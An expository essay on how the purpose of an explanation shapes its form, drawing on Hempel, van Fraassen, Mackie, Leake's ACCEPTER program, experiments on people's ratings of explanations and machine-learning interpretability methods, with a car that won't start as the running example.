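# How the Purpose of an Explanation Shapes Its Form

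## What an explanation is and the three forms it takes

An explanation is an account of why something happened or is the case. People usually want one for some further purpose, such as predicting the next case, guaranteeing that a failure will not recur, repairing a fault, contesting a decision or teaching a student. That purpose is the explanation's end-task. Philosophers of science have disputed what an explanation has to contain for most of a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate begins with the deductive-nomological model, most influentially stated by the philosopher Carl Hempel, which treats an explanation as a deduction from laws. Psychologists have studied how people make and accept explanations. More recently, the question has come up in artificial intelligence, where researchers train models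 that work well and then cannot explain how they work.

In ordinary English, people also explain what a word means or how to bake a pie, but the philosophical theories concern only why things happen, in daily life as much as in science. One of the encyclopedia's standard examples is a police officer explaining that a traffic accident happened because the driver was speeding and there was ice on the road.

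### One car, three explanations

A driver parks at work on a foggy morning and forgets to switch off the headlights. That afternoon, the driver turns the key and hears a click, but the engine doesn't start. "Why did the car not start?" is a why-question, and the fact it asks about, the car's failure to start, is the explanandum. The statements that answer it are the explanans. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) adopted both terms in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, where they applied "explanandum" only to the sentence describing an event, not to the event itself. The looser use is harmless as long as it is clear which description of the event the question is about.

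Suppose the battery holds 60 ampere-hours when full, the headlights draw 10 amperes, and the starter motor in this model needs at least 20 ampere-hours left in the battery. An explanation by derivation then runs as follows.

1. The battery was full at nine, and the headlights were on for five hours with the engine off.
2. With the engine off, the charge left is the charge at the start minus current times hours: 60 − 10 × 5 = 10 ampere-hours.
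3. Below 20 ampere-hours the starter does not turn the engine, and the car does not start.
4. So the car did not start.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* lays out derivations in much the same way, with the conditions and law above a line and the event below it. Anyone who accepts the first three steps must accept the fourth, and someone who knew those three at nine o'clock could have predicted trouble from one o'clock on.

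"The lights were on" is not yet a derivation. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of another car, which overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. The blown tyre alone would not have been enough to predict the accident, because the account names no law and leaves out most of the conditions. Rules of thumb are not enough for a derivation either. Leake's *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (1991) describes a program for understanding news stories whose ready-made explanations included the rule that a car that won't start may have a dead battery. Because of the "may", the rule can suggest a cause worth checking, but nothing can be deduced from it.

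An explanation by mechanism describes what each part does. Turning the key closes a switch, which sends a small current to the solenoid, an electromagnet. The solenoid pulls a pair of heavy contacts together, and a much larger current flows through them from the battery to the starter motor, which turns the engine until it fires. A nearly flat battery can still work the solenoid, so the solenoid clicks, but the battery's voltage collapses as soon as the motor draws current, and the motor can't turn the engine.

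Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations, and their organisation. Glennan (2002) similarly describes a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. On Bechtel and Abrahamsen's account, biologists "explain why by explaining how" and are not satisfied by a law alone. Their example is a fixed limit on the ratio of two quantities in the chemistry of cell respiration. Stating the limit groups many cases of the phenomenon together but does not explain why it occurs. They could say the same of step 3 above. The derivation takes as given that the starter does not turn below 20 ampere-hours, while the trace through the parts at least begins to explain why.

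The third version is for the driver. "You left your lights on. They run off the battery, and only a running engine fills it up again. Five hours took most of it, and what remained couldn't turn the engine over." It differs from the other two in its aim, which is understanding. To understand something is to grasp why it is so, and this shows in what a person can then infer or do. A driver who understands the explanation can work out that ten minutes of radio will do no harm, that an interior light left on over a two-week holiday probably will, and that a jump start needs a decent drive after it. Someone who did not know that the battery turns the engine over would understand much less from the same words.

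### What each person could do with each version

For the driver, the third version is nearly all that matters. The derivation would add the four-hour limit, which is useful if the driver is comfortable with ampere-hours and a nuisance otherwise. The description of the solenoid has no practical use for someone who won't open the bonnet.

Suppose the mechanic fits a new battery and the car still only clicks. The derivation no longer helps, because one of its premises no longer applies and it doesn't identify another possible cause. From the trace through the parts, the mechanic can work out that the solenoid works, so the fault is in the cable, the heavy contacts or the motor, and testing each point in turn with a voltmeter will find it. The driver's version adds nothing to what the mechanic knows about cars in general, but it includes one fact about this car, that the lights were on, which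 may make the search unnecessary.

A manufacturer with several thousand complaints about the same model wants to predict what will happen in cars nobody has inspected. The derivation is well suited to this. If the lights switch themselves off after half an hour, they use 5 ampere-hours, a full battery keeps 55, and the car starts. This prediction is nearly certain, but only for cars that meet the conditions. An old battery that holds no more than 24 ampere-hours would drop to 19 in the same half hour and fail to start the car. The engineers also need the mechanism, to know where in the wiring a cut-off could go, and whoever writes the owner's manual needs the driver's version. So even in a simple case, tasks and forms do not match one to one.

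A critic of the deductive-nomological model objected that people can explain without language, as when a driver shows a mechanic in a Yugoslav garage what has gone wrong with the car. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, dismissed the example as irrelevant because the model concerned scientific explanation, not every use of the word "explain". That is a fair defence of the model. But a driver who points at the right part has given the mechanic what the repair requires, and any account of what explanations are good for has to include such cases.

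### Where the three forms come from

The three forms come from a short passage in a paper about AI, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Drawing on the dictionary sense of "interpret", Doshi-Velez and Kim took interpretability to mean being able to explain something to a person, or to put it in words that the person can follow, but they found no settled formal definition of "explain". Researchers, they reported, had classified explanations as anything from logical proofs, citing Hempel and Oppenheim, to accounts giving "some sense of mechanism", citing Bechtel and Abrahamsen and Glennan among others. The psychologist Frank Keil had considered something broader, "implicit explanatory understanding". Doshi-Velez and Kim did not choose among these. They proposed to settle what counts as a good explanation by experiment, most directly by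 checking whether it helps people with the end-task.

Two sentences of literature review are a weak basis for a taxonomy, and Doshi-Velez and Kim did not offer them as one. The list is also incomplete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions teleological explanation (by purpose) and historical explanation, among others. The three forms also come from research on different questions. Hempel and Oppenheim asked what logical relation holds between the statements in an explanation, Bechtel and Abrahamsen looked at what working biologists produce, and Keil looked at what people have in their minds. These research traditions were largely separate. In *Explaining Explanation*, Keil and Wilson (2000) found surprisingly few attempts to connect the study of explanation with the study of cognition across disciplines.

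One account can therefore take all three forms at once. A lecturer might derive the car's failure from a diagram of the starter circuit while a class follows every step. Hempel would have resisted separating the first form from the third, because he thought a derivation gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected. But the distinction is useful because one form can fail while another succeeds. A valid derivation from true premises stays valid even if nobody in the room can follow it. A driver can gain a sound working grasp of car batteries from a conversation in which nobody deduced anything. A description of a starter motor can be wrong about which part does what and still leave the listener feeling enlightened.

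Before Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, Lipton (2016) had complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers were not first asking what interpretability is for. They regularly called their models interpretable, but few said precisely what they meant or why it mattered. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, and found evidence for the second in a survey of the literature.

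If trust means confidence that a model will predict accurately, a good enough record of accurate prediction supplies it without an explanation, though many papers have offered interpretability as a route to trust. An explanation is useful only when someone wants something that the accuracy score does not measure. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The prediction was correct because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. The model could forecast deaths under existing practice without an explanation, but someone using it to plan triage needed one that traced the link from asthma through treatment to survival.

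Lipton proposed that papers offering after-the-fact explanations should set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanations meet it. This advice is sound, but it leaves open which objectives call for which kind of explanation.

### Neural networks and the methods for explaining them

Most of the models researchers now try to explain are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of many simple units. Each unit typically multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if a unit with this function has weights 1.5 and −0.5 and receives the inputs 2 and 3, it computes 3 − 1.5 and outputs 1.5. Given 2 and 8, it computes 3 − 4 = −1 and outputs 0. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the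 network computes internally while processing a particular input, such as the 1.5 in this example.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". A large language model has billions of weights. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, a long series of small changes meant to reduce the error on example data, and no engineer decides what any single weight is for.

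Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output for any input, read every activation, change any number and run the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move each atom at will. This complete access still does not give most people an explanation they could use. In the terms of the car example, the weights and the input are the conditions, the arithmetic is the rule, and the output follows with certainty, so something very like a derivation is available for everything a network does. (Hempel and Oppenheim might object that arithmetic is not a law of nature.) But nobody can read through billions of multiplications. Even someone who could would not learn from them which numbers to change to stop a particular false answer, and would have to run the model to find out what it would do with a new question.

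We lack an account of neural networks at the level of the solenoid and the starter motor. The variables that matter in a network's computation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call features, are generally not single units or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

Interpretability methods are techniques for explaining the behaviour or the internal workings of a trained model. Six of them matter most for what follows:

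- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, for example whether a sentence is in the past tense.
- Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, in order to change its behaviour.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of a large set, in the hope that a person can put a name to each feature.
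- A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who isolate it, carries out a particular behaviour.
- Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, as a saliency map does when it highlights the regions of an image that most affect a classifier's answer.
- Reading a model's written reasoning means treating the steps that a language model writes out before its answer as evidence of how it reached that answer.

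For each of these, we can ask how faithful the explanation is, that is, how well it matches what the model does. Lipton had already asked this about early methods related to the last two. Changing a single pixel can make a saliency map look very different. When researchers trained a separate model to describe a game-playing system's strategy in words, using human players' explanations as examples, the result could sound plausible without describing how the system made its decisions.

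### The end-task as the test

The car example suggests more generally that the end-task determines which form of explanation is good enough. Leake defended a version of this claim in 1991, against theories that ranked explanations regardless of who wanted them. Real events have too many causes to list. A company's bankruptcy, for example, depends on its managers, taxes, competitors, cash reserves and the bankruptcy laws, among many other things. Every explanation therefore has to select from the causes, and for Leake a selection is good if it gives the explainer the information needed for the goal at hand.

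The claim that an explanation's purpose shapes its form could still be wrong, since one form might turn out to serve nearly every task best. An explanation might also do its job and still be bad because it is false. Scientific research is perhaps the hardest case, since a scientist often cannot say beforehand what the explanation will be for. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede something close to this when they write that there is no complete way of stating what knowledge is, so the best anyone can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge.

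## Turning a purpose into requirements on an explanation

An end-task sets the standard an explanation must meet, but it does not specify what the explanation must contain. The mechanic and the manufacturer may both ask why the car did not start but need different things, and the difference is not visible in the wording of their question. The first step is therefore to clarify the question, before looking for causes.

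### What a why-question leaves unsaid

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and analyses the question into three parts:

- The topic is the fact that the question is about, for instance that the car did not start. It is the explanandum under another name.
- The contrast class is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind, together with the topic itself: why this rather than that.
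- The relevance relation is the respect in which the questioner wants a reason. One person may want the events that led up to the topic, another the standing conditions that made it possible, another the function it serves.

People seldom state the contrast class or the relevance relation, because the setting usually makes them clear. When it doesn't, a true answer can fail to tell the asker what they wanted to know. In van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980), a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. In most homes this answer would be cheeky, because the father wanted to hear that they were expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit around the switch, the son's answer tells him what he needs to know.

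In symbols, a why-question is Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩, where Pₖ is the topic, X = {P₁, …, Pₖ, …} is the contrast class and R is the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if and only if Pₖ and A are true and every other member of X is false. It counts as an answer only if A bears the relation R to the topic and the contrast class. For van Fraassen, the word "because" signals only that A is the kind of reason the questioner asked for.

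The question therefore assumes that the topic is the only true member of the contrast class and that some relevant A is true. In van Fraassen's sense, a question "arises" when the speakers' shared beliefs imply the first assumption and do not rule out the second. People can thus sensibly ask why before they know whether there is an answer. But if their shared beliefs contradict either assumption, the right response is to correct the question.

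The same question can have different right answers depending on the contrast the asker has in mind. Suppose the driver whose headlights drained the battery asks "Why did my car not start?" and means "today rather than yesterday". The answer is that the headlights were left on today and were off yesterday. Now suppose a colleague with the same model also left her headlights on for five hours, but her car started. If the driver asks the same question and means "rather than hers", the headlights can't be the answer, because they were on in both cars. The answer is that the colleague's battery holds 80 ampere-hours when full and the driver's holds 60, so hers had enough charge left for the starter. Both answers are true, but the first is useful for forming a habit of switching the headlights off, and the second for choosing a replacement battery.

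A why-question may have no answer for some contrasts. *The Scientific Image* discusses an old example about paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only some of them. A mother asks why her eldest son has it when her other sons do not, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If she instead compares him with the other members of his country club, who all had untreated syphilis too, nobody can say why only he fell ill.

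This settles only what counts as an answer. Van Fraassen was less confident about how to tell a good answer from a poor one, but he proposed judging it by how probable A is, how far A favours the topic over its alternatives, and whether another answer makes A irrelevant. At one university, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied more often to departments that admitted few people. Within each department, the rates were about the same. The overall rates make "Janet is a woman" seem to help explain why Janet did not get in, but once we know that she applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so the department is the better answer.

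An answer can also favour a topic over its rivals without making it probable. In a numerical example of van Fraassen's, the topic and nine rivals each start with a probability of 9.9 per cent. Given the answer, the topic falls to 9.0 per cent and each rival to about a thousandth of one per cent. On these figures, most of the probability has moved to outcomes outside the contrast class. The answer singles out the topic very well but gives a forecaster no more reason to expect it.

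The theory lets context determine the relevance relation, and critics have objected that any true statement could then count as relevant. It also offers little explanation of how context selects one contrast rather than another.

### One accident, several causes

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson had already shown how much an explanation depends on who is asking. Someone who asks for the cause of a road death might hear four different answers, all of which may be right: multiple haemorrhage from a physician, the driver's negligence from a barrister, a defective brake block from a carriage-builder, and tall shrubbery at the turning from a civic planner.

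*The Scientific Image* disputes that the four answers together make up the full explanation. The planner holds the brakes fixed and says the accident need not have happened if drivers could have seen round the corner. The carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and says the same about better brakes. Each compares the accident with a different alternative, and nobody can hold a thing fixed and vary it at the same time. A road-safety board could accept both claims, cut the shrubs and recall the vehicles, but it would then have answered two questions, each for whoever can act on the answer.

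Philosophers who looked for a single criterion for "the" cause of an event disagreed in much the same way. Of those listed in *The Scientific Image*, one chose the factor we control most, another observed that the cause is often outside our control, another chose the unknown factors, and another the most variable ones. These answers conflict as definitions, but they can all be accurate descriptions of what different people need to know.

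On this view, an omniscient being with no interests would have no explanations, only the information needed to answer any question that came up. Someone with complete access to a neural network's weights is in a similar position.

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) offers a way to make the choice of comparison explicit. When experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient, and that no other sufficient set was present. The short circuit wasn't enough by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler overhead. Other sets of conditions, such as one that included an overturned oil stove, could also have started a fire. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

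Hardly any set of conditions is sufficient for a house fire whatever else happens, because a nuclear explosion could always destroy the house first. Mackie therefore judges sufficiency within a causal field, the range of cases in which the cause has to distinguish those where the effect occurs from those where it doesn't. Asking what caused a man's skin cancer may mean asking why he developed it now and not earlier. The field is then his own life, and exposure to radiation may be the cause. The question may instead be why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. The field is then the men who were exposed, and radiation cannot be the cause because they were all exposed to it. The cause may be something as yet unidentified in his constitution.

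The field is the case in question plus its contrast class, so Mackie and van Fraassen describe the same choice in different terms. Mackie adds a quick test that rules out as a cause anything present in every case under comparison. He considers it generally arbitrary whether a feature is treated as part of the field or as a possible cause, as long as it isn't treated as both. A purpose makes the choice much less arbitrary. A homeowner who is not going to rebuild the house can put its timber frame in the field and treat the wiring as a possible cause, while an architect drafting building rules would do the reverse.

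### From a surprise to a list of checks

In a 1991 article, Leake discusses Hanson, Mackie and van Fraassen, and goes further by describing the needs that produce the contrast. The process starts with an anomaly, a conflict between a new fact and what somebody believed or expected. The anomaly prompts a goal, and the person forms a plan to reach it. The plan requires information, and this need gives the person a particular purpose in explaining. That purpose determines which checks to apply to the causes that an explanation cites.

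Leake's main example is a company with high taxes, foreign competition and outdated equipment, but low labour costs because it has no union. Rumours of trouble spread and the company's stock plummets. The managers announce that there will be no layoffs, but a week later word gets out that they will lay off 20 per cent of the workforce. For a worker who believed the pledge, the layoffs are an anomaly. The worker wants to avoid being out of work again and plans to find another job before the next round, so the purpose of explaining the layoffs is to find something that would give warning.

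Leake builds the checks from nine properties of causes, or evaluation dimensions. All are matters of degree, although the discussion treats them as yes-or-no tests:

- Predictive power: the cause makes the event likely. Speeding may have caused a tyre to blow out, but nobody expects a blowout whenever they see a speeding car.
- Timeliness: the cause comes early enough for someone to act on it.
- Distinctiveness: the cause departs from what people would expect in that setting.
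- Knowability: the person can find out that the cause is present, by looking or by running a test.
- Causal force: the cause helped bring the event about and is not merely a sign of it. "All New Haven restaurants are bad" predicts another awful meal without giving any reason why the food is bad.
- Repairability: the person can fix the cause.
- Independence: nothing else will bring the cause straight back. Replacing a television's fuse is pointless if a faulty power supply will burn out the new one.
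- Blockability: the person can prevent the cause next time.
- Desirability: whether the outcome, or an action that led to it, was good or bad.

Leake works out which dimensions apply to prediction, repair, control and blame, and names distinctiveness for tracing a mistaken belief. For the other four purposes, Leake describes the kind of cause needed without reducing it to dimensions. The table follows the same division.

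| Purpose of explaining | Who has it in the layoffs case | What the cited causes need |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the event to things already believed | Someone who doubts the news | No dimensions given: causes and links that fit existing beliefs |
| Connect the event to unexpected conditions | Someone who trusted the managers and wants to correct the error | Distinctiveness |
| Find predictors | A laid-off worker who wants warning next time | Predictive power, timeliness, distinctiveness, knowability |
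| Find repair points | A politician who wants the workers called back | Causal force, repairability, predictive power, independence |
| Clarify the situation to predict effects or choose a response | A worker deciding whether to wait or look elsewhere | No dimensions given: causes that show how long the layoffs will last |
| Find controllable causes | A worker still employed who wants a safer job | Causal force and blockability, plus the four dimensions for prediction if nobody can block the cause permanently |
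| Find actors' contributions | A manager who wants to deflect blame | Blockability, timeliness and predictive power (could the actor have foreseen and prevented it?), and desirability |
| Find motivations | A factory owner learning from other managers' decisions | No dimensions given: the goals and priorities behind the decision |
| Build a derivation within a theory | A consultant with a theory of how population trends force layoffs | No dimensions given: causes that the theory covers |

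Leake does not claim that the nine purposes are exhaustive. The requirements are not entirely settled either. For repair, one passage lists three: the cause must still be in effect, the person must be able to repair it, and it must be unusual for the device. The section on repair instead gives the four dimensions in the table, which are also the ones the program tests in its printed output.

In the table, interventions such as repair and control require causal force, because changing a mere sign of an outcome does not change the outcome. Prediction requires only a reliable early sign. Control often requires prediction as well, as Leake (1990) points out in *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations*. Someone who burns a cake may know that the oven was too hot and how to turn it down. But turning it down for everything would leave other dishes underdone, so the cook also has to predict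 when a lower temperature is needed.

### The layoffs, for a worker, a politician and an investor

The worker who wants warning next time can use the explanation that the stock price fell, pressure to cut costs grew, and the managers gave in. If that is right, the fall in price meets all four requirements. It makes layoffs likely, it came before them, it was unusual, and anyone can look it up. The worker does not need to be able to change the stock price to use it as a warning.

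The stock price is nearly useless to the politician because no local government can prop it up. High taxes would be a much more useful cause to find because the government can lower them. If they led to the layoffs, lowering them might make the factory profitable enough to call the workers back. The explanation must also show that the cause is independent, since cutting taxes would not bring the workers back if foreign competition would force the same layoffs at any tax rate. Repair differs from prevention here too. Leake notes that a new union may well protect workers against future layoffs but is unlikely to make the company reverse the present ones.

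Leake gives no investor's explanation of these layoffs, but we can use the dimensions to work one out. Suppose an investor wants to sell before the next company gets into this kind of trouble. The stock price was useful to the worker, but it fails on timeliness here, because the investor has already lost money by the time it falls. The managers' private decision to cut jobs comes earlier and predicts the layoffs very well, but outsiders don't know about it. Leake makes the same point about takeovers, which raise a stock's price but which companies plan in secret. Outdated equipment is a more promising sign, if the investor can learn about it from company reports or a visit and if most competitors have newer machines. High taxes are a poor sign for comparing companies in the same town, since all of them pay.

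A long enough explanation could serve all three people by mentioning the stock price, the taxes and the equipment. Each person would still need the checks to identify the part to act on.

### Why the cold mattered to the Challenger explosion

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch in 1986. Leake lists several causes. The design of the solid rocket boosters relied on rubber O-rings to hold a seal. The approval procedure allowed managers to override the engineers' warnings. The booster flames were hot enough to burn through the seals. The cold on launch day made the seals brittle.

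Earlier shuttles with the same design, the same procedure and equally hot flames had flown without exploding, so an explanation that cites only those causes does not account for why this launch failed. The cold was distinctive, and it could be known early enough to be useful. It therefore supported the prediction that trouble was likely on cold days but not on warm ones. Leake reports that while the shuttles were grounded after the accident, many people argued that launches should continue whenever the temperature was above a certain level.

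An explanation that gives a cause closer to the event can be less useful. "The boosters burned through and flames reached the main fuel tank" is accurate, but an engineer who waits for the next burn-through will learn of the danger too late to abort the launch.

Booster design does not work as a predictor because every launch in the field had the same design, but it may still have been a major cause. If the comparison includes boosters with better seals, the design makes the difference, and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did redesign the seals. Astronauts, meanwhile, refused to fly until the shuttles were repaired. Engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and NASA put heaters on the launch pad. Some people proposed moving launches to Hawaii, where it is warmer. Leake quotes the astronaut John Creighton on this pattern: "If you're an engine man, you want the engine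 fixed". As in Hanson's accident, each group emphasized a different cause, but here each group could also do something about the cause it emphasized.

### A program that applied the checks

Leake implemented part of the theory in ACCEPTER, a program for understanding news stories. It reads a story one fact at a time and stops when a fact conflicts with its expectations. It then offers explanations adapted from a stored library, and a user picks one and states its purpose. ACCEPTER traces the chain of causes and tests them on the dimensions relevant to that purpose. It accepts the explanation if some of the causes together pass the tests, and otherwise reports the problem. Leake ran it on about 20 simple stories and about 30 explanations, covering the Challenger explosion, the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down by accident, celebrity deaths and defective cars.

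ACCEPTER could accept an explanation for one purpose and reject it for another. In a story about the recall of a defective car, it accepted "the manufacturer has bad quality control" for predicting defects but rejected it for guiding repair, which required an explanation that identified the failed part. In a version of the story in Leake's 1990 paper, that part is the transmission. The program had no stored plan for repairing transmissions, but it had a general plan for replacing components, so it accepted the explanation.

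Another story concerned Swale, a racehorse that died suddenly at the peak of its career. One explanation was that racing had strained a heart with a hereditary defect. ACCEPTER classed the race as observable and the defect as unobservable, but found that an electrocardiogram could detect the defect, so an owner could use the explanation to screen other horses. Another explanation was that a trainer had accidentally given Swale an overdose of performance-enhancing drugs. The program found that the trainer could have refrained but would not have expected a death, since such drugs do not usually kill. It still found cause for blame, because giving the drugs was illegal.

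These results show that the requirements are precise enough for a computer to apply, but they are weak evidence that the requirements are the right ones. Leake wrote the knowledge the program used to test each cause, and the article doesn't compare the program's assessments with those of mechanics, horse owners or engineers. Some of the tests are also very simple. The program treats an action as undesirable if its memory classifies the action as illegal, and the "tests" for hidden causes are just names, without descriptions of how to carry them out.

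A more important limit is that a user has to supply the purpose. The theory runs from anomaly to goal to plan to purpose to checks. ACCEPTER detects the anomaly but does not derive the goal, plan or purpose from it. Leake left those steps for future research. They are often the hard part, because a surprised person may not know what to do about the surprise or may have several goals at once. The purpose may also be dishonest, like that of Leake's used-car salesman, who prefers a false explanation.

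A more recent formal account also needs to know what the listener is deciding. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, describe a listener who has a set of possible actions, each with a reward that depends on how things actually stand. An explanation is good to the extent that it improves the expected reward of what the listener does. In slightly simplified notation,

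Goodness(m) = Σₐ π(a | m) · R(a) − Σₐ π(a) · R(a),

where m is the explanation, π(a) is the probability that the listener takes action a before hearing it, π(a | m) is the probability afterwards, and R(a) is the reward of a in the actual situation. Suppose our driver suspects the starter motor and is about to spend £300 on a new one, when all the car needs is a £20 charge. The driver would then have to pay for the charge as well, £320 in all. "You left your lights on" changes the action and saves £300. To a driver who was going to charge the battery anyway, the same true explanation is worth nothing on this measure.

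Harding and colleagues also consider a speaker who doesn't know what the listener has to decide. A speaker who can list the likely decisions can weight each one. For a speaker who can't, they propose a stand-in called the manipulation game. The listener picks one variable to change, and scores according to how often that change would alter whether the explanandum holds, across the ways things might have been. This is a sensible default for a listener who may want to intervene but a poor one for a forecaster, because a reliable warning sign that has no effect on the event scores zero.

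### A procedure

The theories of the question and of the purpose together suggest five things to settle before looking for an explanation.

1. Name the user. Whether a cause is knowable or changeable depends on who needs it. In an example of Leake's, a team loses because its players failed to concentrate. That may help the coach, who can watch them in the locker room before the next game, but not a gambler who has to bet without seeing them.
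2. Name the action, including the options the user is choosing between. An insurer deciding whether a death was suicide needs to know only that the policyholder died in an airliner crash, as Leake observes, while the family's lawyer still has to find out whether negligence caused the crash. Once every remaining explanation leads to the same action, the user can stop.
3. State the contrast, by writing out the question with "rather than" in it. Check that the alternatives really did not happen, and set aside any factor that is the same in all of them.
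4. List the causes the user can observe or change. For prediction, they must be visible in time. For repair or control, the user must be able to alter them, and altering them must alter the outcome.
5. Say what error the user can tolerate. The novice owner of a car that often won't start in cold weather can keep it in the garage on cold nights, in another of Leake's examples, without knowing what else is wrong. If the cold turns out to be irrelevant, little is lost. An engineer who clears a shuttle for launch needs an explanation that leaves out much less.

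The pneumonia model that Lipton described, which rated patients with asthma as lower risk, shows what the procedure adds. The user is a doctor deciding whether to give a patient urgent care. The doctor needs to know why the model rates a patient with asthma as low risk, rather than at least as high a risk as a similar patient without asthma. The doctor can observe the asthma and change the treatment, and can tolerate a few unnecessary admissions but not a preventable death. In Mackie's terms, the aggressive treatment behind the low rating was part of the field, but the doctor's decision takes it out of the field because the treatment can now vary. The explanation therefore has to include whether the risk would stay low without that treatment. A correct list of the patient details that lowered the score would not meet this requirement.

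## Whether usefulness can decide how good an explanation is

A correct list of the details that lowered a patient's risk score may not help the doctor. That could make it a bad explanation, or a good one that this doctor doesn't need. If usefulness is the only standard, a false explanation that serves its purpose is a good one.

### How a task changes people's ratings

Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, gave people the same facts but different tasks. Participants read about 16 invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism whose light-seeking photoreceptors make it rise to the ocean's surface by day, where it replenishes its oxygen. They then rated one explanation of why a particular specimen rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanation cited the category (it's a glenta, and glentas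 rise), the mechanism (the photoreceptors) or the function (the oxygen), or it was circular ("Because some things can rise to the ocean's surface").

Three groups knew that after each rating they would have to predict whether a new, hidden item had the same property. One group would learn the item's category, another its causes and another its function. A baseline group only rated explanations. The results cover 412 people, after the researchers excluded 95 others who failed a memory check. These were the average ratings:

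| Task | Category explanation | Mechanism explanation | Function explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from category | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 |
| Predict from causes | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| Predict from function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| No prediction | 3.04 | 6.76 | 7.22 |

Each kind of explanation scored about half a point higher with its matching task than its average with the other two. The effect is statistically reliable but small. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.77 for the kind of explanation and 0.04 for its interaction with the task. Vasilyeva and colleagues had expected something like this small shift on top of stable preferences.

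The stable part of people's ratings is hard to reconcile with a pure usefulness theory. Under that theory, people who were about to predict from category should have rated "because it's a glenta" highest, but they rated it more than three points below the mechanism explanation. People predicting from causes also rated mechanism explanations no higher than people predicting from category did. Only people thinking about functions rated them lower, so part of the effect may be that a task makes people mark down a competing kind of explanation.

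The task might also have changed which question people thought they were answering. *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, describes a second experiment that addressed this by asking explicitly why the specimen rises, as opposed to not rising. Participants now played a museum assistant who had to group exhibits, work out what produced their features, or identify what the features were for. The matching task again raised ratings for mechanism and function explanations, but the rise for category explanations was not statistically significant. The analysis covered 496 people and excluded another 317, a large share, who had failed the memory check. At the end, participants also judged how probable some explanations were, and the task made no detectable difference. Vasilyeva and colleagues are cautious about this result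 because the effect of the task may have worn off by then.

These findings describe how people judge explanations, but they can't settle how people should judge them. The experiments did not test whether people who preferred the matching explanation went on to predict better, because participants made predictions only to keep the task in mind. The three serious explanations all came from facts that participants had been given, so the ratings also can't show whether usefulness makes up for an explanation being false. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, review related work and report that explanations satisfy people more when they seem to support useful learning, but that these impressions are imperfect.

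### Can anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen argues that the context of a why-question determines what counts as a relevant answer, and he applies this to an old puzzle. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from its height, or the height from the shadow, but normally only the first calculation seems to explain anything. In van Fraassen's story, the owner of a tower says he made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old when he built it. It later emerges that he may have chosen the height to cast a shadow of a certain length. In that context, van Fraassen suggests, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

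Critics replied that the shadow does no such thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out that what explains the height is the builder's desire for a shadow, which came before the tower, so causes still explain effects and not the reverse. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, were among these critics, and they also had a more general objection. It runs roughly as follows:

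1. A statement A is a relevant answer to a why-question if it bears the relevance relation R to the topic and its contrast class.
2. The formal analysis puts no limit on what R can be.
3. For any two true statements A and P, we can define a relation that A, and nothing else, bears to P and its contrast class.
4. If somebody asks "why P?" with that relation in mind, "because A" is the only relevant answer.

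"Jupiter is larger than Saturn" could then be the only explanation of why a car did not start. In Kitcher and Salmon's own example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of where the planets were would count as an answer. Van Fraassen could not reject the description as false either, because background knowledge doesn't contradict it.

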